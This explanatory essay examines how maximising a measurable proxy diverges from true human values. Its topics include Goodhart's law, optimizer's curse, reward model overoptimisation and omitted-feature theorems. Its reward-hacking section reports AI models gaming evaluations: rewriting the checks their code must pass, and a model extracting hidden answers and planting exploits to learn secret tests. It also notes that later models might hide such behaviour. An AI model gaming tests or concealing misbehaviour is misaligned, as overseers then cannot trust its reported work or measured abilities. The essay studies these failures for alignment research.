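# Proxy problems in turning human values into an objective to maximise

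## What it means to turn a value into something to maximise

A proxy problem arises when people care about one thing, pick something simpler to stand in for it, and then pursue the stand-in. For example, they might measure test scores because they care about education, or count steps because they care about health. Economists, philosophers and social scientists have written about this pattern. So have artificial intelligence researchers, because an engineer who wants a system to choose well has to give it some score to choose by. The problem is worst when the system maximises, meaning it looks for the option with the highest score and takes it, because anything the score misses then makes no difference to the choice.

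A value is anything that people care about, such as happiness, friendship, beauty, fairness or keeping one's word. Maximising a value requires numbers, which usually come from a utility function. This function gives a number to each outcome, or way things could turn out, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. "Utility" here does not imply usefulness or pleasure. Suppose a person with a free evening prefers a concert to dinner with friends, and dinner with friends to a walk. The numbers 10, 9 and 8 make up a utility function for that person's evening, and so do 3, 2 and 1, because both sets rank the three options in the same order.

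V stands for the true objective, the ranking or score that reflects what people value. U is the proxy, the function that somebody measures, writes or learns from data, and that a person or a machine then maximises in place of V. Philosophers dispute whether V exists, but one can assume it does for the sake of argument, since a proxy can only be wrong in comparison with something. The philosopher Sven Neth draws the same distinction in *Against Proxy Optimization*, between "true utility" and "proxy utility". His true utility can include moral and aesthetic value as well as what is good for the person concerned.

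The proxy U can differ from the value V in several ways. It may leave out part of V, as a step count leaves out most of what makes up health. It may include the right things but weigh them badly. For example, if V is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, somebody may settle for x + y. Or it may measure something nobody cares about that tends to go along with something they do care about.

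The function is used in a decision rule, and the standard one is expected utility maximisation. For each available action, the rule multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action and adds up the results. It then selects the action with the largest sum. Suppose the concert is outdoors and has a utility of 10 if it goes ahead and 0 if rain stops it, while dinner has a certain utility of 9. With a 20% chance of rain, the concert's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the rule selects dinner. With a 5% chance, it is 9.5, so the rule selects the concert. The rule has one slot for probabilities and another for utilities, which correspond roughly to beliefs and values, as the forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* observes. Any function that returns a number for each outcome will fit the utility slot, whether or not that function is V.

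A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. If a planner gets the person to the concert by lying to the friends about dinner, and the outcome is recorded as "an evening at the concert", the score is still 10. One can fix this by describing the outcome more fully, as "an evening at the concert, after a lie", and giving that a lower score. Philosophers call this consequentialising, and Neth allows any amount of it in the true utility function. However, it makes the function longer, and somebody has to think of the lie in advance.

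### Three tasks that look like one

Giving a machine our utility function involves three tasks: representing our preferences as numbers, writing the function down, and having the machine maximise it. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

Numbers represent a person's preferences if they match what the person prefers. When the person chooses between certain outcomes, only the order matters, so scoring the concert, dinner and the walk 10, 9 and 8 works as well as scoring them 100, 5 and 1. The two sets differ once the choices include gambles. On the first set, a coin toss between the concert and the walk averages 9, the same as dinner, so the person should be indifferent between the toss and dinner. On the second set, the toss averages 50.5 against dinner's 5, so the person should much prefer the toss. Preferences over gambles still do not determine the numbers completely.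 Doubling the first set and adding three gives 23, 21 and 19, and the toss again averages the same as dinner, 21. Decision theorists therefore normally treat a utility function u as interchangeable with any au + b where a is positive. The 10 does not measure an amount of anything inside the person, and nobody needs to have the numbers in mind. Representation theorems show that a person with sufficiently consistent preferences has such a function whether or not anyone ever finds it.

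Writing the function down is much harder. If outcomes differed in only twenty yes-or-no respects, there would be 2²⁰ of them, a little over a million, and a full list would need a considered score for each. A short formula avoids this by assuming how the respects combine, but the assumption may be false. Neth describes a dilemma between broad and narrow functions. A broad function responds to many features of the world and might well capture what people value, but people typically cannot write it out and use it. A narrow one, such as money, is easy to write out, but for most people it is a poor account of what matters. Neth doubts that having a machine learn the function from people's preferences would be any easier than constructing a proxy, because under suitable assumptions learning someone's preferences and learning their utility function are the same task.

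A written score does not have to affect what anyone does. A walker can glance at the step count at bedtime and change nothing. The score starts to matter when it is used as the utility U to be maximised. How much it matters depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high values of U, for instance by searching more options. A university department that reviews its publication count once a year applies very little pressure. Neth describes a department that maximises the count as its proxy for research success and floods the journals with variations of the same paper. Computers can search far more options than a committee can, and Neth gives the heavy optimisation pressure in AI training as one reason to expect worse problems there.

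Loose discussion of machines with utility functions often confuses these tasks. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument that very capable AI systems would behave as if maximising expected utility. This is a claim about representation. If the argument works, an onlooker could describe the systems' behaviour with some utility function, but an engineer need not have written that function, and it need not resemble the one the engineer had in mind. Someone may make the same mistake about people, reasoning that they have consistent preferences and therefore a utility function, which should be put into the machine. The first step needs a consistency that people may lack, and the last replaces V, a function that merely exists, with U, one that somebody managed to write.

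### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about U is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people pursue the measure itself. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, describes how he came to it in *Whither Now?* (1997).

Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart to find out how predictable the public's demand for money was. He found a fairly stable relationship for both narrow and broad measures of money. The Bank used this result as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, because if demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, it could rely on interest rates instead. It introduced the new system in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the relationship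 for broad money broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Goodhart's explanation is that the new policy changed how banks behaved. They were now free to compete for deposits, and bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it straight back. He also noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

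Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper that first referred to the law as *Problems of Monetary Management*. The paper covers British experience after 1971, which Goodhart sums up in the 1984 reprint as "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which separates four forms of the law, quotes the 1975 wording that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his memoir, Goodhart drops "tend to" and says that the regularity collapses when a government relies on it.

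Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities, but ones that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. His example is an attempt to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Where couples marry before they have children, ring sales and births may well rise and fall together, but a shortage of rings does not prevent a birth.

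The Conservative government elected in Britain in 1979 made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its financial strategy, although the Bank, and Goodhart in particular, had warned that the link between broad money and national income was too unreliable to support such a target. In one month of 1980, when the authorities lifted a remaining control on bank deposits, broad money rose by nearly 5%, while the Bank had forecast a little over 2%. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s, but incomes did not surge to match, and inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted. The measure looked terrible while the thing it stood for improved. This fits Goodhart's law in its original sense, which is that U stops tracking V, and V can then move either way.

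The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim about harm in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more heavily decisions rest on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. For example, school tests are a useful sign of what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching, but once scores become the aim of teaching, the tests lose that use and the teaching gets worse. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell and Goodhart with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first.

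Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording, which Strathern (1997) used in *'Improving ratings'*, adapts a line Keith Hoskin had written the year before. Her version doesn't mention statistics or government, so it applies to exams and hospitals as readily as to money. It also leaves out the original's hedge. Plenty of targets do some good before they do any harm, and her version doesn't indicate when the harm begins.

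### Six free evenings

A small example raises the question of what a score can miss. The person who likes concerts, dinners and walks has six free evenings, and a planner chooses one activity for each. It can repeat any activity without limit. The person gives a concert 10, dinner with friends 9 and a walk 8, and the planner picks the plan with the highest total score.

That total is U, and V is whatever the person values about how those six evenings go. With three choices on each of six evenings, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible plans. A planner applies little optimisation pressure if it compares only three plans the person has sketched, and as much as the example allows if it compares all 729.

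The example deliberately makes the planner's task easy. It never rains, nobody falls ill, and the three activities cost the same. The person gave honest scores and would give the same ones again if asked about any one free evening on its own. The planner follows the rules and makes no arithmetic mistakes. If the plan it chooses is still poor, the cause must be something the scores leave out.

The scores don't show whether the evenings differ from one another (variety), why a concert absorbs this person when it would bore someone else (interest), or whether an evening with friends is real or a perfect imitation (realness). There is no reason to expect the scores to miss all three in the same way, so it makes sense to test each one separately.

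## How a proxy comes apart from its target under selection

The planner with six evenings to fill can compare three plans or all 729 using the same scores, but mistakes in those scores matter more when it compares more plans. If one plan in a hundred has a score that is much too high, a planner comparing three plans will probably not encounter one, while a planner comparing all 729 certainly will and is likely to pick it. This kind of selection makes U diverge from V in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

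### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four forms of the law regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional form, U is V plus noise, so selecting for high U also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because skill and speed matter too. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

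The extremal form appears when selection goes beyond the range in which people observed the link between U and V. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how damage rises with the reading will then underestimate the damage in a hurricane. People can correct for noise in a measure if they know how large it usually is, but a record of ordinary weather doesn't show how the gauge behaves in a hurricane.

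In the causal form, someone changes U directly, whereas in the previous examples they only used it to choose. Suppose a teacher alters the pupils' grades. Grades correlate with learning because learning produces them, so altering a grade doesn't change how much a pupil has learned. In Steele's example, restricting ring sales to slow population growth is the same mistake. The change doesn't have to be extreme, and even raising a single C to a B has this problem.

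Adversarial cases require other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which they treat as possibly a legend, is a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more of them, even though the authorities hadn't misread any statistics.

Real cases often mix the forms. When the Bank of England dropped its lending controls in 1971, it changed the process that generated the money supply, which is the causal form. Banks then bid for deposits for their own profit, which is the adversarial form.

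### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate happens to be large and positive, and usually both contribute.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by about $2, and five that lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by about $100. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate averages about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore loses $20 roughly nine times in ten. Searching further makes this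 worse. With fifty bad actions, the highest estimate among them would average about $205, and the action would still lose $20.

The usual remedy is to discount high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. This works if the agent knows how uncertain they are. If it underestimates the uncertainty for some actions, a wide enough search will favour those actions.

Goodhart's Curse, a term coined by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the same reasoning to the objective itself. Suppose people try to convey V to a machine, and the machine ends up with U. Maximising U tends to select outcomes where U is higher than V, even if U's errors average out to zero. Better information would have helped the agent in the dollar example, which was wrong about the facts, but under Goodhart's Curse even an agent that predicts every outcome perfectly still tends to choose outcomes that U overrates.

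Designers might try to avoid this by having the machine treat U as an uncertain estimate of some further target and act cautiously while it remains uncertain. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which this fails because the designers wrongly define the target as whatever human brains most want. At first the machine knows little about brains, so it takes people's objections as evidence and holds back. Later it scans a brain, concludes that what brains most want is heroin, and stops treating objections as informative. Its estimate of the target as defined is now accurate, and people had been safe from the faulty definition only because the machine didn't yet know what brains most want.

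The story shows that this kind of caution can run out, but not how often a wrong U leads to disaster. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and credits Garrabrant with a simple case where selecting hard on a noisy measure turns out well.

### When the error is normal

Suppose that V and an error X are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other, and that both are standard normal, meaning each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let U = V + X. V and X are interchangeable in this sum, so if an option has U = 4, the expected value of each is 2. In general, the expected value of V given U is U/2.

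V's share of U is half because V and the error X have equal variances. In general, the share is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If X had three times V's standard deviation, V's share would be only a tenth.

Suppose that, in the equal case, somebody draws several options at random and takes the one with the highest U.

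| Options searched | Average U of the pick | Average V of the pick | Average V if one could pick by V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

V keeps rising, but it falls further short of both U and what a person who could see V would get. This is not a proxy failure, because raising U never lowers the expected V. If only U is visible, picking the highest U is the best policy available, and a pick with U = 4 has a below-average V only about once in 400 times.

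Strathern's version of the law still holds in this example. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when V and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between U and V among options above a threshold shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. So among the options with the highest U, U is nearly useless for telling which has the higher V. Selecting by U has still worked, since all of these options have a high V, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

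### When the error has a heavy tail

Selection can have a different result if extreme errors are more common. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, expected V returns to its ordinary average as people select for higher and higher U.

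Suppose V is standard normal, as before, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. One option in a thousand has an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a V above 5. Almost every option with a very large U therefore has a very large error and an ordinary V. V averages 0 across all options, about 1.1 among those with U above 4, about 0.3 above 10, and about 0.03 above 100, so selecting harder on U raises the average V at first and then loses nearly all of that gain.

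Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is meant to keep the language model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely, because the language model can behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer whose score is vastly too high. Its average reward then rises greatly while the penalty stays near zero, and its answers are no better than before.

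To see whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source ones. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result. The researchers warn that they couldn't search the whole space of possible texts, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of V.

Light-tailed error guarantees very little when it isn't independent of V. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and only options with V between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal but more spread out than V. An option with an extremely high U then almost always has V in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because options with V near 1 need slightly less error to reach a given U. Either way, stronger selection eventually stops improving expected V.

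### Useless and harmful over-optimisation

Over-optimising the proxy U may be useless for the true goal or harmful to it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak in the first case and strong in the second. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "weak" and "strong" a little differently, so "useless" and "harmful" are safer terms.

Whether selection does harm also depends on what it is compared with. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 4 to 100 lowers V from about 1.1 to almost zero, which is worse than stopping earlier but no worse than picking at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a more harmful case, in which V is never negative and the largest errors go with the smallest values of V. Expected V then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, so random choice would have been better. Oddly, V falls faster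 in their example when the error's tail is lighter. How the error depends on V can therefore matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They reason that nobody can write V down, so nobody can measure how the gap between U and V is distributed or predict where V will start to fall. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation fixed on principle. I find it convincing that we can't predict where V will start to fall. The claim that harm is a plausible default is weaker, because the theorems behind it cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing an error's distribution is no evidence that it is a bad one. Still, a developer who can't tell whether the turning point is near has a reason to be careful, even if most turning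 points are far away.

### Experiments in which the experimenters choose V

To see V turn downwards, one must be able to measure it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as V. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of these back for testing, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

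With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better.

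Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the team cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

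Independent normal noise cannot explain these curves, because it would let V rise forever. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise follows some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law is at work. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on V, since answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes may also have features people dislike. The experiment is limited by its use of another reward model, rather than a person, as V.

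Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial worlds, such as grids to cross and trees of choices. In each world they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies that differed from it to varying degrees, and optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped after its initial rise in 19.3% of experiments.

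Their explanation is geometric. A way of behaving can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, so it can be treated as a point in a space with flat walls. Each reward function is a direction in that space. Imagine a walker who wants to get as far east as possible but is told to go as far as possible in a direction 27° east of north. Progress east represents V, and progress in the instructed direction represents U. In open country, the walker follows the instructions and moves somewhat east, so both rise. Then the walker meets a fence that runs 18° west of north. Walking along it still raises U, but V falls because every step now leads west. Greater pressure makes such a fall more likely, because each new wall bends the path further from the direction of U.

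Karwowski and colleagues use this to construct an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall. In the walker's case, knowing a limit on the angle between the directions of U and V makes such a guarantee possible. East is 63° away from the instructed direction. If somebody knows that V's direction is at most 63° from U's, then any step within 27° of U's direction is sure not to lower V. The fence is 45° off, so the walker should stop on reaching it. Stopping there can also miss gains, because a walker who wanted to go north would have done well to follow the fence, and somebody who knows only the 63° limit can't tell which way the walker wants to go. A limit on the angle is also the sort of knowledge that Maier and colleagues think developers lack.

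### Reward hacking in 2026

Researchers now mostly call these failures in AI "reward hacking", which means raising the proxy reward in ways that bypass or damage the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts cases by what the model exploits. A model may exploit surface features, for instance by padding its answers because raters favour long ones. It may also invent plausible reasoning for an answer it reached by a shortcut, exploit the biases of whatever judges it, or interfere with the test itself, for instance by rewriting the checks its code is supposed to pass.

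According to the survey, the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured has since appeared in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model has finished its first pass through the training data. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Wang and colleagues call the decline "a structural guarantee", which is too strong because many of Karwowski's experiments showed no decline.

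A more recent case affects the measurement of AI systems as well as their training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) reported in June that it had found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

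The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts. Counting them as failures, its normal practice, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement and says that the prompts and task wording may affect how much a model cheats. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post, but says this did not change its conclusions.

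Two proxies fail here. Passing the tests is meant to show that the model did the task, and the time horizon is meant to measure what the model can do. Counting cheats as failures only partly fixes the time horizon, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and because METR can only count the cheating it detects. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, but says it might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it.

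### Where maximising a proxy does no harm

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks in a wall, and bricks in the higher rows earn more points. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, as Kwa and colleagues mention. The agent then gets the same reward for every brick, so the proxy U doesn't reflect the bricks' different values. But an agent that clears the whole wall maximises both U and the game score, and nothing it can do with the ball affects anything people value outside the game.

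A narrow domain is not enough to prevent proxy failure. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for checkpoints learned to circle endlessly collecting them and never finished the race. The damage stayed inside the game, but the proxy still failed. Breakout is safe because the proxy U and the target V are highest in the same place. Arbital's example of smiles and happiness shows how the two maxima can differ. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, so it scores well on a count of smiles. But covering everything in microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness, would score highest.

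V can also rise more than U, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls "reverse Goodhart". Somebody who starts walking to raise a step count may also sleep better and get to know the neighbours, so their life improves more than the count does. Such a case is easy to construct from the normal example, in which V falls short of U by the error X. If another person's true objective instead exceeds U by X, it equals 2U − V. Its expected value given U is 2U − U/2, or 1.5U, so this person gains more than U on average, and the surplus grows as U rises. Maximising their true objective directly would be better still, but pursuing the proxy never makes them worse off on average.

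Every example of a shortfall has a mirror image of this kind, so mathematics alone can't show that human values will be what falls short. The usual further reason for expecting this is that U omits some of what V depends on, and getting more of what U counts uses up time, money or materials that the rest needs.

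## What happens to values the objective leaves out

A company that recommends videos can easily measure its advertising revenue. It is harder to measure whether viewers got anything out of the videos, and very hard to measure the videos' effect on a community. Designers tend to build the objective U from what they can measure, so U may omit something people care about a great deal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to these omitted values when a system maximises U with limited resources.

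The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. V depends on all the features and rises with each of them, while U depends on only some. Every feature has a lowest possible value, and increasing any feature uses more resources. A state is feasible only if it needs no more resources than are available.

The example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the community's well-being. The true value, V, is the sum of the four. The squares of the features can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy objective, U, counts only revenue and quality.

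Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. This uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100), and V is 16. As the system raises revenue and quality to 5, diversity and well-being fall to 5, and V reaches 20, its highest possible value. U can still rise, so the system keeps going. When revenue and quality reach 7, diversity and well-being are down to 1 and V is back at 16. A final step to 7.07 takes diversity and well-being to 0. It adds only 0.14 to U and lowers V by almost 1.9, to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, V eventually drops below its starting level whichever two features the proxy includes.

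### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

The same thing happens to any omitted feature in the model. Suppose the system has reached a feasible state that maximises U, but an omitted feature, say diversity, is still above its minimum.

1. Lower diversity slightly. The new state costs less, so it is still feasible.
2. U stays the same, because it doesn't depend on diversity.
3. Spend the saving on something U does count, such as revenue. Costs change smoothly in the model, so the saving always pays for some increase.
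4. U is now higher than before, which contradicts the assumption that it was as high as it could be.

So when U is at its maximum, every omitted feature must be at its minimum.

This proof doesn't use V, so the result holds however much people care about the omitted feature. Neth points out that the result therefore also covers proxies that merely correlate with their target. If V is x and U is y, then x is an omitted feature, and maximising y drives x to its minimum even if the two used to rise and fall together. This is one mechanism for Goodhart's law.

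The proof shows where the system ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. It also assumes in step 1 that lowering an omitted feature always saves resources, so the theorem applies only to values that compete with U for resources and doesn't cover values that U needs. For example, if users leave a platform when its community turns nasty, letting well-being fall also cuts revenue. A system that maximises revenue will then preserve only as much well-being as revenue requires, but this may be well above the minimum.

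### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving some features to their minimum could still be worth it if the others rise enough. Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before. V is x + y, but U is just x because beauty is hard to measure.

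The best feasible state splits the resources equally. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and V is about 6.64. Maximising U instead takes beauty to 0. This still uses 1 of the 20 units, because 2⁰ = 1, and the other 19 buy a happiness of about 4.25, which is then also the value of V. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the system might get there like this:

| Step | Happiness (U) | Beauty | V |
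|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend unused resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Lower beauty to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Lower beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Lower beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

V rises at first but ends well below where it started. If the system instead starts from x = 2 and y = 2, V goes from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether the proxy did harm depends on how good things were to begin with.

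Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition under which every incomplete proxy does harm, and they call it compactness. It sets aside the features' minimums and requires that, for any level of V, nobody can keep moving the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or pushing V below that level. They prove that if this holds, maximising any incomplete proxy can push V arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however ugly the world gets. If beauty could fall to −100, the system would lower it that far to gain an extra 0.07 of happiness, and V would be about −96.

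If the only resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the set of feasible states is not compact, because x can fall without limit. If V = x + 2y and U = y, each unit moved from x to y lowers V by 1 and raises it by 2, so V rises with U however far the system goes.

Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it leads to harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, which may not be possible in the real world. In the example, beauty can't fall below 0, so somebody who starts from (2, 2) ends up better off. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any V with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The rankings stay the same, and maximising happiness still leads to the same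 poor state, but compactness now fails because V can never go below 0.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest V has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising U takes all omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot reach the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising U then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, because the best state has beauty at 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty scores above 4.25, but fails at (2, 2).

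These conditions also assume less about V. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. Someone who doubts that values come in meaningful amounts can accept both.

Assuming Actual Balance, however, comes close to assuming the conclusion it supports. If maximising the proxy takes beauty to its minimum, and every state with minimal beauty is worse than the present, it follows directly that maximising the proxy leaves us worse off. In any real case, the main difficulty is showing that the condition holds. For a university department that maximises its publication count, one would have to show that publishing papers of no significance would leave it worse off than now, however many it published. That is easy to believe about the significance of research, but the equivalent claim about a minor feature may be false. The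 peer reviewers of the original model had a similar concern. According to NeurIPS's review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), they questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings and found the conditions hard to interpret.

The size of the loss matters too, because measuring V properly takes resources. In the example, maximising happiness alone yields about 2.4 less V than the best state. According to Neth, it would be worth giving up as much as that amount of V to find out what V is and maximise it directly.

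### Giving a value too little weight

A proxy can also include everything people care about but get the weights wrong. Suppose a household divides its budget between food and heating, spending a fraction f on food and h on heating, and the value of the split is V = ½ ln f + ½ ln h, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra pound matter less than the last, and makes V fall without limit as spending on either good approaches zero. Maximising a function of this form means spending on each good in proportion to its weight, so the best plan is to spend half on each. A planner that gives food a weight of 0.9 and heating 0.1 will instead spend 90% of the budget on food.

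With those weights, V is ½ ln 0.9 + ½ ln 0.1, or about −1.20, compared with −0.69 for the best plan, a loss of 0.51. The equivalent loss in money is the budget cut that would lower V by the same amount if the household spent the rest correctly.

| Proxy weights (food / heating) | Loss of V | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
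| 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.76 | 94% |

The loss equals the KL divergence between the true weights and the proxy's weights. It is tiny when the proxy's weights are slightly wrong and grows without bound as the proxy's weight on heating nears zero.

This depends heavily on the logarithm. If V is ½√f + ½√h instead, even a planner that ignores heating completely does no more damage than halving the budget would. If V is ½f + ½h, the household doesn't mind how it divides the money, and ignoring heating does no harm. So before predicting disaster from an underweighted value, one needs to know whether more of something else can make up for losing it. The logarithm may be a fair description of heating in a cold winter, but it would be a very poor one of a second kind of breakfast cereal, because more of the first kind could replace it.

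### The fragility thesis

Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that human values as a whole are fragile, meaning that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of them yields a nearly worthless result. He wrote that losing any one of several values would be enough to ruin the future, though he didn't think this was true of every value. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. He also imagined a future in which people feel they have made discoveries and found love but have done neither, and another with no conscious beings.

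The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a general argument behind these examples. The closest he has found relies on the extremal form of Goodhart's law:

1. U and V go together among the options that people are familiar with.
2. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space of options.
3. In that larger space, the correlation breaks down, so a very high U is no evidence of a high V.
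4. The option with the highest U is therefore, on average, no better than a random one.
5. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody.

The third step needs the most support. Carlsmith thinks anyone who uses this argument has to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The omitted-feature theorem gives one reason it might, and heavy-tailed errors give another. But some errors don't have this effect, as in the earlier example where V and the error were both normal.

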